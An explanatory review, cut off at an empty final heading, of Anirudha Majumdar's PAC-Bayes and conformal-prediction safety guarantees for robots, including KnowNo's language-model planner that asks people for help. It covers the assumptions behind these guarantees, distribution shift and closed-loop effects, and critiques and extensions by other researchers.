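# Limits and critiques of Anirudha Majumdar's statistical safety guarantees for robot learning

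## What do Majumdar's guarantees promise, and what do they assume?

Anirudha Majumdar, a roboticist at Princeton University, co-directs the university's robotics initiative and works with Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Toyota Research, according to Princeton Engineering's *Majumdar and Wissa are leading growth in ‘humanity-driven robotics’* (2026). Engineers can train a robot in a thousand rooms and see it do well in most of them, yet still not know how often it will fail in new ones. In much of his research, Majumdar and various co-authors use existing data to compute an upper limit on that failure rate in advance.

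Majumdar's guarantees are of two main kinds. PAC-Bayes control, from 2018, covers control policies, the rules that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. KnowNo, from 2023, covers robots that get their plans from a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) and ask a person when the model's output is uncertain.

### Where the cases come from

Majumdar uses "environment" to mean everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the object a robot arm has to pick up, or the obstacles and wind a drone encounters. Environments are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each one is drawn separately from the same distribution, as when someone spins the same wheel before every run to decide which household object the arm has to pick up.

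Suppose the person instead tips 500 objects into a bin and pulls them out blindly, without putting any back. The draws are no longer independent, since a mug that has been drawn can't be drawn again. But every order of the objects is equally likely, which makes the sequence exchangeable. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., because every i.i.d. sequence is also exchangeable. If the person hands the robot the easy objects first, the sequence is neither i.i.d. nor exchangeable.

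Majumdar's methods need only a sample from the distribution, not knowledge of the distribution itself. This is much of their appeal, since no one can write down the probability of every possible kitchen. The basic guarantees cover only new cases from that same distribution, though the later PAC-Bayes work includes a looser bound for environments that differ from the training ones by a known amount.

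### A bound for control policies

Majumdar and Goldstein (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, borrowed their result from supervised learning, where programs learn to label inputs from labelled examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of a learned program on inputs it has not seen. Majumdar and Goldstein noticed that robot control has the same structure. The environment plays the part of the input, the robot's whole run plays the part of the label, and the cost of the run plays the part of the error. A bound proved for the one problem therefore holds for the other. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, gave the fuller account, which states the bound as follows:

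true expected cost ≤ training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

Cost is a number between 0 and 1. In the obstacle experiments, a collision has cost 1 and a collision-free run has cost 0, so the expected cost is the failure rate. The left side is the average cost over every environment the distribution could produce, which nobody can compute. The training cost is the average over the N training environments, which the designers can compute if they can simulate the robot or run the real one in each.

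The square root is a penalty for having seen only a sample of environments. The method produces a randomised policy, so P is a probability distribution from which the robot draws its policy. P₀ is another distribution over policies, which the designers must fix before they look at any training environment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖P₀), measures how far training has moved P from P₀, and is zero if they are the same. Fitting P closely to the training environments usually moves it far from P₀, which increases the penalty. The symbol δ is the accepted chance that the training sample was misleading. With δ = 0.01, the inequality holds for at least 99% of the training samples the designers might have drawn. The training procedure picks the P that minimises the whole right side.

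In the basic test, a simulated wheeled robot drove at a fixed speed through a walled area with 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles, steering by a depth sensor with 20 rays. P₀ gave equal weight to each of 50 candidate steering rules, so KL(P‖P₀) is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. With 100 training environments and δ = 0.01, the other logarithm is about 7.6, and the penalty is between 0.19 and 0.24. With 10,000 environments, the penalty falls below 0.03.

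Majumdar and colleagues use this formula for training but report a tighter figure from the same theory. That figure is the highest true failure rate that is still statistically compatible with the training cost. A rate is compatible if the divergence between two biased coins, one with that rate as its probability of heads and the other with the training cost, stays below (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / N. The team checked the resulting guarantees by running the policies in 100,000 new environments.

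| Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

More data hardly improves the robot's performance. It mostly tightens the guarantee, which rises from nine points below the measured rate to about one point below it. This is good evidence that the bound is useful in a small problem, with 50 rules and a simulator that runs a trial in a hundredth of a second.

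Richer policies widen the gap between guaranteed and measured success. When the team let the robot tune ten continuous steering parameters, again on 100 environments, measured success rose slightly to 92.5% but the guarantee dropped to 77.6%. A neural network trained to grasp 2,000 simulated objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% and a measured rate of 82.0% on 1,000 new objects. A real drone avoided its obstacles in 18 of 20 flights, close to its guaranteed 88.6%, but the team had computed that guarantee from simulated environments, and 20 flights are too few to confirm it.

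The bound applies to the randomised policy. It caps the average over the rules the robot might draw from P, and a single rule could be worse than that average. Majumdar and his coauthors acknowledge this limit. They note that safety-critical uses may call for a deterministic policy, and leave that to future work.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Language models tend to assign lower probabilities to long sentences than to short ones, regardless of their quality as plans. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023), on which Majumdar is the last author, avoids this bias by turning planning into a multiple-choice test.

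Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list, and prompts the model for the letter of the correct option. The probability the model gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. Every option whose confidence reaches a threshold goes into the prediction set. If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks the person a question, such as which bowl to use, and the person picks the right option or halts the robot if that option is missing.

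Conformal prediction supplies the threshold. The team collects a calibration set of 400 scenarios, each with an environment, an instruction and the person's real goal, and labels the right option in each. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks. Each scenario's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right option.

For an error level of 15%, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the cut-off is the 341st smallest score. If that score were 0.7, the prediction set would include every option with a confidence of at least 0.3.

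The number is 401 because it includes the new scenario's score, which is still unknown, along with the other 400. If all 401 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank among them. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the prediction set contains the right option. Statisticians call the probability that the set contains the right option "coverage".

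The 85% guarantee holds however good the language model is, but a model with poor judgement produces larger prediction sets, so the robot asks more questions. This is why the method has outlasted PaLM 2, the Google model the team mainly tested it on. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes language models for robot planning and still uses the KnowNo procedure to build its prediction sets from i.i.d. scenarios. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed actions.

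### One calibration set or all of them

The 85% in this calculation is an average over random draws of both the new scenario and the 400 calibration scenarios. A team calibrates only once, though, and the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that coverage for any fixed calibration set is near the target but may be below it.

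*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that, for i.i.d. data and scores without ties, the coverage from a randomly drawn calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 400 examples and a 15% error level, the distribution has parameters 341 and 60, a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. Nearly half of calibration sets therefore give less than 85% coverage, and one in a hundred gives less than about 81%. A team that calibrates at 85% can claim only about 81% coverage for its particular calibration set with 99% confidence.

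Ren and colleagues correct for this in KnowNo by calibrating at a stricter level, chosen so that the Beta formula yields the coverage they want with 99% confidence. To get 85% coverage with that confidence from 400 examples, they have to lower the error level from 15% to about 11%, which moves the cut-off from the 341st smallest score to the 357th. More options pass the higher cut-off, so the robot asks for help more often. A larger calibration set would reduce the correction, but slowly, because the spread shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples.

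Exchangeable cases are enough to guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that exchangeability is not enough for the stronger claim about the set actually drawn, because the calibration scores need not settle around their true distribution. This does not contradict KnowNo, which assumes i.i.d. scenarios, but a user who can defend only exchangeability can claim average coverage without the 99% confidence statement.

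### What the statistics leave out

The coverage guarantee applies to a list of options. It extends to task completion only if the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly, the person answers truthfully, and the robot can carry out the plan. Ren and colleagues state all these conditions in their paper, but a reader who sees only the abstract's phrase "statistical guarantees on task completion" will miss how much the guarantee depends on them.

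In the kitchen trials, a mobile robot at an office counter handled drinks, snacks, sponges and bowls, with a target success rate of 85%. Its plans were right in 87% of cases, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. The paper attributes the difference to low-level control, the software that turns "pick up the sponge" into arm movements, which worked about 86% of the time. That is consistent with the completion rate, since 86% of 87% is roughly 75%. If low-level control stayed at that level and failed independently of planning, the planner would have to be right about 99% of the time for the robot to finish 85% of its tasks. The guarantee covers only the plans, and it held for them, but task completion was nine points below the target.

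In another experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food on a table, and the two rates nearly agreed, at 76% for plans and 74% for tasks, with a target of 75%. (For plans with several steps like these, the team calibrates on whole sequences.) The arm failed to pick up an object only once in 50 trials, but the team had put clear tape on items such as the toy waffle so that the suction gripper could hold them.

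They also changed the test to deal with perception errors. The object detector often confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the team altered the distribution of scenarios to keep such items apart. This is legitimate because the guarantee holds for whatever distribution supplies the cases. But the new distribution left out some of the scenes most likely to make the robot fail, and nothing would filter out those scenes in a real kitchen.

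The experiments did not test the condition about human answers. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful help throughout, and in the sorting task they simulated a person with fixed tastes in food. If someone misreads the question and picks the metal bowl, the resulting failure is not included in the 15%. They say future versions should account for human error in the calibration, along with uncertainty in perception and control.

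Even when every assumption holds, both methods bound the average failure rate and don't guarantee the outcome of any single run. A KnowNo robot that meets its 85% target may still fail in 15 scenarios out of 100. In some of these, the person sees that the right option is missing and stops the robot. In others, the prediction set contains only one option, which is wrong, and the robot acts on it without asking, for example by putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

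## What happens when the robot is deployed in different environments?

### A drone that trained in simulation

A robot can leave the distribution its guarantee covers by moving from a simulator to a real room. The drone's 88.6% success guarantee came from 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, so it applies to further courses in that simulator. The test flights took place in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres, where the motors and air could behave differently than in the simulator.

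Majumdar and colleagues tried to make the simulation and the hardware test alike. They fitted the simulator's flight model to measured flights, and they fixed the drone's height at one metre and its speed at about two metres per second. The drone carried no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured from the drone's position. The test therefore left out the sensor errors that a drone would face outside the laboratory.

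The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99% for its true success rate. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but also with a drone that crashes on one in four courses. If the true rate were 90%, the team would need about 1,200 flights to rule out rates below 88.6% with 95% confidence.

### A bound for shifts of known size

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their 2020 paper extends the bound to address it. The extension assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(D′‖D) between the deployment distribution D′ and the training distribution D is at most some number B. The basic bound applies the same measure to policies rather than environments.

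The calculation has two steps. The first gives the ordinary upper limit c on the failure rate under D. The second finds the largest failure rate c′ that satisfies

c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B

The left side is again the divergence between two biased coins, with c′ and c as their chances of heads. The step is valid because reducing an environment to "crash" or "no crash" can only discard information. The divergence between the two crash rates therefore can't exceed the divergence between the two distributions.

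The limit rises quickly with B. If c is 7.0%, the limit is about 19% when B is 0.0819 and about 43% when B is 0.5. Once B reaches 2.66, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The team tested the extension in simulation, changing only the size of the obstacles between training and testing. All the obstacles in a course had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. Training courses favoured thin obstacles, with an average radius of 0.49 metres, while in test courses every radius in the range was equally likely, for an average of 0.60 metres. For these two distributions, B is 0.0819.

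| Training courses | Ordinary guarantee (no shift) | Guarantee with B = 0.0819 | Measured success on test courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89.3% | 72.4% | 91.9% |
| 1,000 | 91.1% | 76.2% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 93.0% | 80.3% | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 81.5% | 92.0% |

The extended guarantee held every time, with at least ten percentage points to spare. The ordinary guarantee would also have held under the shift with 500 or 1,000 training courses, but only because it was loose. With 5,000 courses, it guaranteed 93.0%, which is more than the robot achieved. More training data makes the guarantee tighter, so a smaller shift can break it.

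The team knew B because they had defined both distributions. Outside a simulator, nobody has a formula for either one. Estimating B from deployment environments would be largely pointless, since anyone with enough of them could apply the ordinary bound to them directly. With 5,000 courses from the test distribution, the ordinary bound guaranteed 89.0%.

Any method that uses this divergence also has a mathematical limit, because KL(D′‖D) is infinite if deployment can produce environments that training never could. If even one real course in a thousand had an obstacle wider than the simulator's maximum, no finite B would be correct.

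The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other, so slightly wider obstacles count as a small change even if training never included them. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, used this distance to generate harder versions of known objects, such as mugs with smaller openings, and retrained the robot on them. A real arm then grasped 95% to 97.5% of 40 common objects, compared with 90% after training on randomly assembled shapes. However, their bound limits only the cost that a learned model predicts, which may differ from the robot's actual cost.

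### A penalty that depends on the controller

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, criticise Majumdar's extension for using a constant penalty for shift, regardless of which controller the robot uses, and for requiring costs with a fixed maximum.

Suppose two controllers each crash on 7% of training courses, but one keeps well clear of obstacles and the other barely clears them. Wider obstacles would raise the second controller's crash rate more, yet with B = 0.0819 both get the same limit of about 19%. Training doesn't favour the safer one either, because adding B to every candidate's score doesn't change which candidate scores best. When each run is scored only 0 or 1, minimising Majumdar's extended bound therefore selects the same policy as minimising the ordinary one.

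A maximum cost of 1 is natural for crashes, but less so for a quantity such as the distance from a target. Engineers can cap such a cost, but Herceg and Antunes point out that the cap is tedious to calibrate and makes the cost less sensitive near its upper end.

Their replacement uses the Wasserstein distance. For a controller K, it has the form

expected cost under D′ ≤ expected cost under D + L(K) × ρ

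Here ρ is an assumed upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment disturbances, such as gusts of wind. L(K) is the most that the cost can change, under controller K, per unit of change in the disturbance. Going from training to deployment moves disturbances by at most ρ on average, so it changes the expected cost by at most ρL(K). A PAC-Bayes bound, computed from recorded disturbances, then limits the expected cost under D. This bound allows unbounded costs if extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

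In a linear system, L(K) is the largest factor by which the controlled system amplifies a disturbance. With ρ = 0.08, the penalty is 0.24 for a controller that amplifies disturbances up to threefold and 0.40 for one that amplifies them up to fivefold. The penalty therefore pushes training toward controllers that amplify disturbances less.

Herceg and Antunes tested this on a simulated double integrator, which behaves much like a cart on a frictionless track. The controller had to keep the cart near its target for ten time steps despite small random pushes. When they shifted the average push, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound fell below the measured cost at every training set size, while the new bound with ρ = 0.08 stayed above it. The robust controller also had a lower cost under the shifted pushes.

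This is good evidence that ignoring a shift can invalidate a PAC-Bayes bound. It is weaker evidence that the repair would work on a real robot, because Herceg and Antunes chose a shift within the radius ρ, whereas someone deploying a robot would have to choose ρ without knowing the shift. But ρ is easier to judge than B because it has a physical meaning, as a distance between disturbances.

The computable version of the bound also requires a linear system with known equations, which excludes a drone steered by a neural network. It doesn't fit the costs in most of Majumdar's experiments either. A collision cost can jump from 0 to 1 when an obstacle moves a tiny amount, so no finite L(K) exists. Engineers would need a smoother cost, such as one based on the distance to the nearest obstacle.

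### Detecting a harmful shift from failures

Researchers can use a robot's failures to detect a shift in its environments even when they can't put a limit on the shift in advance. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) did this with the PAC-Bayes bound in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, a paper from Majumdar's group. If the bound limits failures to 10% in the training distribution and the robot fails far more often than that after deployment, the environments have probably become harder.

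This required a bound on the one policy that the robot runs. They used a newer form of the PAC-Bayes theorem, which covers a single policy drawn from the trained distribution but has a larger penalty. Majumdar and colleagues had left this problem to future work.

Suppose the average cost over n trials exceeds the bound by τ. The p-value is the probability of an average at least this bad if the new environments were no harder than the training ones. Farid and colleagues prove that, whenever the PAC-Bayes bound holds,

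p ≤ exp(−2nτ²)

With a 10% bound, three failures in three trials give τ = 0.9 and a p-value of at most 0.008, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Smaller changes take many more trials to detect, about 10 for an observed failure rate of 50%, 38 for 30%, and 150 for 20%. A robot whose failure rate had doubled from 10% to 20% could fail about 30 times before the test detected the change. Part of the delay comes from the p-value formula, which has to work for any cost between 0 and 1. For plain successes and failures, an exact binomial test would detect the 20% rate after about 40 trials.

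In the main experiment, the team trained a robot arm on 500 simulated mugs and obtained a bound of 10%. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. It raised no alarm for ordinary mugs. The team also placed mugs over wider and wider areas, and on the real arm the detector raised an alarm only at the widest range, half a metre.

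Similar tests with a drone used ten flights for each condition. A fan at full power, producing wind of up to about 5 metres per second, triggered the alarm, but courses with fewer obstacles did not. On courses with narrower gaps, the upper limit on the p-value was 0.19, too high for an alarm. Ten flights can be too few to detect a change that people would recognise as making the course harder.

This approach has the advantage of ignoring harmless changes. In one simulated test, the obstacles had a new arrangement that was no harder for the drone. Two standard detectors, which look for unusual outputs from the neural network, raised the alarm for 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, compared with 0.1% for the new method. Those detectors would also have missed the wind, because wind doesn't show up in the depth images the network receives.

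The main drawback is that the robot may have to fail before it can detect the shift. Three crashes by a delivery drone would do far more harm than three failed attempts to lift a bowl. Farid and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that later versions could use predicted costs instead. The method is also designed for a fixed batch of trials, so an operator who checked after every trial and stopped at the first alarm would get more false alarms than the stated rate. The team leaves continuous monitoring to future work.

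### Correcting the simulator with real trials

Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality before deployment by running the same task in both. Majumdar's group first looked for a way to use an inaccurate model of the world without risking a false guarantee. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) used the model only to construct P₀, the policy distribution that the designers fix in advance. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any such P₀, so a poor model weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

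In one experiment, a robot arm had to lift mugs, which were modeled as hollow cylinders. One policy was trained on each of 50 sets of 50 generated cylinders. The weight given to each policy was then chosen using 500 detailed mug models. The resulting guarantee was 94.6%, up from 93% for an earlier method that used the same mugs.

The benefit was larger in a drone task with little data. With 980 training courses, the new method limited the expected cost to 20.9%, compared with 29.8% for an earlier method. The most useful model was also inaccurate, placing 30 obstacles in each course when the target courses had 23, so the drone practised on harder courses than it would meet.

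However, the "real-world" environments in this work were simulated. The mugs came from a library of 3D models, and the guarantee covers other simulated mugs from the same source. On a real arm, the policies succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts, but the team used only ten different mugs. Like the drone's 20 flights, this evidence is encouraging but too limited to confirm the guarantee.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, a paper that Majumdar co-wrote, dealt with the gap directly. Their method, SureSim, tests a finished policy in many simulated environments and repeats a random few of those tests on the real robot. It then estimates real performance as

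average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired tests

If the robot scores 70% in simulation but does 8 percentage points worse in reality on the paired tests, the estimate is 62%. The method also computes a confidence interval, which gets wider if the simulator is badly wrong but remains valid.

One test used a policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The team measured how well it handled about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and gave partial credit for incomplete runs. With 60 real objects alone, the 90% confidence interval averaged 18.7 percentage points wide. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed it to 16 points, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed by over 25%. The reduction was over 20% for π0, a general-purpose robot model that the team had fine-tuned on seven objects.

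These gains depend on how well simulated scores predict real ones. The correlation between them was 0.72 in the tomato test and 0.59 in the successful π0 test. In another π0 test, with easier starting positions, it was about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. Unlimited simulation wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty in the average correction depends on the number of real trials.

SureSim validly assesses how well a policy works in reality, a question the drone experiment left open. But it assumes that the real environments are i.i.d. draws from the distribution where the robot will work. Badithela and colleagues treat their 120 objects as a stand-in for that distribution. A robot moved to a workshop full of metal tools would need new real trials.

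### Thresholds that adapt during deployment

KnowNo has the same problem. If a team calibrates it on requests from one office and then moves the robot to a family home, the 85% guarantee no longer applies. In *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025), Liang, Luo and colleagues observe that in real deployments, new data are rarely exchangeable with the calibration data. They plan long routes with a fixed calibration set, but for nearby moving obstacles they use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its safety margins as new observations arrive.

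The statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the basic adaptive method in 2021. It replaces the fixed error level with one that changes after every prediction:

new level = old level + γ × (target error rate − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the prediction set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 15% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0085, which makes the next prediction set larger or leaves it unchanged. Each success raises the level by 0.0015. The level can't drift far below 0 or above 1, so over a long period the decreases and increases must nearly cancel out, which happens only if about 15% of predictions are misses.

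This argument doesn't assume exchangeability or anything else about where the cases come from, but it controls only the average miss rate over a long run. With these settings and a starting level of 15%, the theorem guarantees a miss rate within 8.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions, and within one point after 8,600. It gives no probability that the next prediction set will contain the right answer. Starting from that level, a robot entering an unfamiliar building could miss up to 18 times in a row before the method includes every option.

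The method also needs feedback after each prediction on whether the set contained the right answer. This is easy to get for moving obstacles, because the robot soon sees where they went. It is harder for KnowNo, because when the robot acts without asking for help, nobody tells it whether it chose correctly.

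## What happens when the robot's own actions change what it encounters?

A guarantee can fail even if the robot's environments match the calibration set, because the robot's actions help determine what it sees next. Suppose a robot arm has to sort three toy foods. If it puts the egg in the wrong bin, the next description of the scene has the egg in that bin, and the language model is given a question that would never have come up after a correct move. The steps depend on one another and can't be reordered, so they are neither independent nor exchangeable.

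Changing a threshold causes a similar problem. Engineers record how a robot behaves, compute a safety margin from the recordings and install it. The robot then moves more cautiously, takes different routes and encounters situations that the recordings don't contain. Majumdar's group calls this closed-loop distribution shift.

The PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by treating a whole run as one case, so the cost already includes everything the robot's actions led to. But they cover only the policies the training procedure produced. KnowNo adds a threshold to a language model that someone else trained, so it needs a different solution.

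### Whole tasks as calibration cases

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that basic conformal prediction doesn't cover several steps in a row. In multi-step KnowNo, they calibrate on whole tasks. Each calibration example is a full sequence with the right option labelled at every step, and each step starts from the result of the correct actions before it. Labelling 400 of these sequences takes about four hours.

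The confidence of a sequence is the lowest confidence the model gave to the right option at any step. If the right options in a three-step task received 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the sequence has a confidence of 0.4 and a score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The sequences are i.i.d. even though the steps inside them are not, so the team can compute a cut-off from their scores as in the single-step case. A cut-off of 0.7 again sets a minimum confidence of 0.3, which now applies at every step of every task.

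The guarantee holds even though the robot has to act before it has seen the whole sequence. The lowest score in a sequence meets the threshold exactly when every score does, so applying the threshold at each step gives the same result as applying it to the finished sequence. With a target of 75%, the prediction set contains the right option at every step in at least 75% of new tasks.

That statement concerns the sequence of correct steps, so the robot also has to follow that sequence. If the first prediction set contains the right option, the robot takes the correct step, with or without help. The second step then starts from the kind of situation the calibration assumed, and the same reasoning applies to each later step. If a set leaves out the right option, the robot may act wrongly, and the later sets have no guarantee. The 75% figure still holds because the task already counts as a failure.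 But KnowNo doesn't guarantee recovery, and after an early mistake the robot could make several more without asking for help.

Ren and colleagues note in their proof that incorrect actions may cause a distribution shift. The same shift happens if the arm drops the egg or the person gives a wrong answer, even if the planner made no mistake. When several options are acceptable, the guarantee also depends on which one the person chooses. The calibration follows the acceptable option with the highest confidence, so the software ranks the options and asks the person to choose the highest-ranked acceptable one. Someone who prefers to sort the apple before the egg could give an acceptable answer and still take the robot off the calibrated sequence.

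A simpler way to cover several steps is a union bound, which adds up their error rates. If the total error over three steps must stay below 25%, each step can miss at most 8.3% of the time, so each needs about 91.7% coverage. Ren and colleagues criticise earlier work on robot planning as too conservative because it used such bounds.

A union bound is more conservative when misses cluster in the same tasks. If misses are independent, three steps at 91.7% coverage are all covered in 77% of tasks, only two points above the 75% target. If the misses all fall in the same difficult tasks, all three steps are covered in 91.7% of tasks, and the robot has asked for more help than the target required. Sequence calibration can target 75% in either case because the lowest confidence in each sequence already reflects how the misses cluster.

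### Obstacle boxes that work from any viewpoint

KnowNo's calibration follows the right action at each step. But a robot crossing a room has many acceptable routes, and the one it takes depends on where it detects obstacles. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024), with Majumdar as last author, therefore introduces a calibration that doesn't depend on the route.

Their four-legged robot carried a depth camera and used 3DETR, an existing neural network that draws three-dimensional boxes around objects. If a box is too small or in the wrong place, the robot may treat part of a chair as free space. The team simulated 400 rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs, and ran the detector from 2,000 sampled positions. For each room, they found the smallest enlargement that made the boxes enclose every visible chair from every position. This enlargement is the room's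 score, and conformal prediction selects a value that should be large enough in at least 85% of new rooms.

Calibration enlarged each box by 0.75 metres on each side. This margin allows for the worst of the sampled positions, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which of them the robot visits, and engineers can change the route planner without recalibrating. A baseline calibrated on average over positions as well as rooms enlarged the boxes by only 0.05 metres.

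Such large boxes could block much of a room, so the software treats a point as occupied only if every view so far has placed it inside a box. If the enlarged boxes enclose the chairs from every position, their overlap does too, so the robot can safely shrink the blocked area as it moves. The planner keeps the robot inside the space already identified as free.

With the worst-case method, the robot never hit a chair in 100 new simulated rooms. With the baseline, it hit one in 14% of rooms and mistook part of a chair for free space in 54%, although the limit for such errors was 15%. The baseline exceeded the limit at every level the team tested, and the worst-case method never did.

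The team also changed the planner to give ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal. The baseline's detection errors rose to 64% of rooms, but its collision rate fell to 2%, so changing the planner can alter the collision rate in ways the detection errors don't predict. The worst-case method still had no collisions, and its detection errors rose only from 0% to 2%.

On the real robot, the worst-case method was safe in 27 of 30 chair layouts (90%), while the baseline hit a chair in half of them. The 95% confidence interval for the method's safety rate is about 73% to 98%, which is consistent with the 85% target but doesn't confirm it. The real layouts also differed from the calibration rooms. They had four to eight chairs, and the team arranged some of them to create narrow gaps or hide the goal. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover these layouts, so the result is encouraging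 for the method but doesn't directly test the theorem.

The method makes the robot more cautious, and Dixit and colleagues report that the robot reached its goal in slightly fewer simulated rooms than the baselines did. They also tested versions that used some of the 400 rooms to fine-tune the detector. With 200 rooms for fine-tuning and 200 for calibration, the enlargement was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of test rooms. With 100 rooms left for calibration, the enlargement rose to 0.93 metres and the completion rate fell to 76%.

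Dixit and colleagues list as a limitation that they assume static obstacles, since a person could walk into space that the robot has already marked as free. They also acknowledge that checking every position is infeasible. The theorem covers all positions but the calibration used 2,000, so a reading taken between two of them is safe only if the detector doesn't suddenly get worse over a short distance. The method allows for any route through a room, but the rooms must still be i.i.d., which rules out a new kind of room.

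### A controller that looks more often when uncertain

In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (October 2026), Li, Tan and colleagues measured how far a conformal threshold can drift when a robot's behaviour depends on it. They studied vision-language-action policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. They didn't test Majumdar's methods, but they used the same conformal rule to set a threshold for individual steps.

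Li and colleagues gave a policy four wordings of the same instruction and measured how much the resulting actions disagreed. They did this at each replanning step, when the policy looks at the scene again and chooses new actions. Using successful runs, they set a threshold meant to flag 10% of these steps. On another suite of simulated tasks, where the typical disagreement was about twice as high, the threshold flagged 39%. This shift came from changing the tasks, not from the robot's own actions, as it would if KnowNo were moved from an office to a home.

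The team then calibrated and tested the threshold within one suite. It flagged 15.6% of steps when the policy replanned on a fixed schedule, but 33.3% when disagreement between the wordings set the schedule. This adaptive controller carried out eight actions before replanning if the wordings agreed, and only one if they disagreed strongly.

Suppose a run has 80 actions, eight of them in a difficult stretch. If the policy replans after every eight actions, it makes ten checks, one of them in the difficult stretch. If it replans after every action in that stretch, it makes 17 checks, eight of them there. Nearly half the checks now come from the difficult stretch, although the task is no harder.

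The increase appeared in every task, so a different mix of tasks can't explain it. Li and colleagues claim the 10% guarantee only for a monitor that checks on a fixed schedule and doesn't change the robot's actions. Even that claim seems too strong, since the fixed schedule produced 15.6%. One possible reason is that the calibration and test runs used different tasks from the suite.

KnowNo avoids this failure because its calibration sequences follow the correct actions whatever the threshold is. The problem would return if a designer let the robot's uncertainty determine how often it consulted the language model.

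Li and colleagues suggest recalibrating on the adaptive controller's own runs until the threshold stops changing, or reweighting the calibration data to match those runs. They leave both to future work.

### An extra margin for each policy update

Recalibrating on the robot's own runs changes the threshold, which changes the robot's behaviour again, so recalibration alone isn't enough. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, June 2026) presents a method that accounts for this change. It applies to controllers that use an approximate model of how the robot moves and leave a safety margin for the model's errors.

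The paper lists KnowNo among methods that require exchangeable data and don't apply under distribution shift. This objection is fair if the tasks change, but too broad for shifts that the robot causes, since KnowNo's sequence calibration handles those as long as the earlier steps were correct.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which a statistically valid margin makes a safe system unsafe. A point on a line is safe while its position is zero or higher. The model has the control's effect backwards, so commands that it predicts will move the point up move it down. During calibration, a constant command happens to keep every run safe. Engineers then measure the model's error and add a safety margin based on it. In response, the controller issues stronger commands, which the model predicts will move the point away from the boundary but which instead drive it across in every run.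 Few real models would be this wrong, but the example shows that a margin calibrated under one controller may not keep the system safe under another.

The method updates the controller in rounds. After each round, the team collects new runs and chooses the smallest margin that satisfies

new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Here q is the conformal cut-off for the model errors in the new runs, and κ is the most those errors can grow per unit of change in the margin. If the old margin is 2.0, q is 1.6 and κ is 0.3, the new margin is about 1.69. Reducing the margin to 1.6 would ignore the larger errors that a less cautious controller might encounter.

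The starting states must be i.i.d., and a small change in the inputs to the robot, model or controller must have a limited effect. An abrupt contact, such as a foot hitting the ground, can violate the second condition. The value of κ given by the standard formula also grows exponentially with the length of the run, which can make the margin impractically large for long tasks.

In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin covered the model's error in 99.8% of runs, against a target of 90%. Calibrating only once covered the error in 66.8% of runs, and recalibrating every round without the extra term covered it in 87.2%. The experiment supports the claim about coverage, but it doesn't show that the extra caution prevented any collisions, because all three methods kept every run safe.

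### Pedestrians who react to the robot

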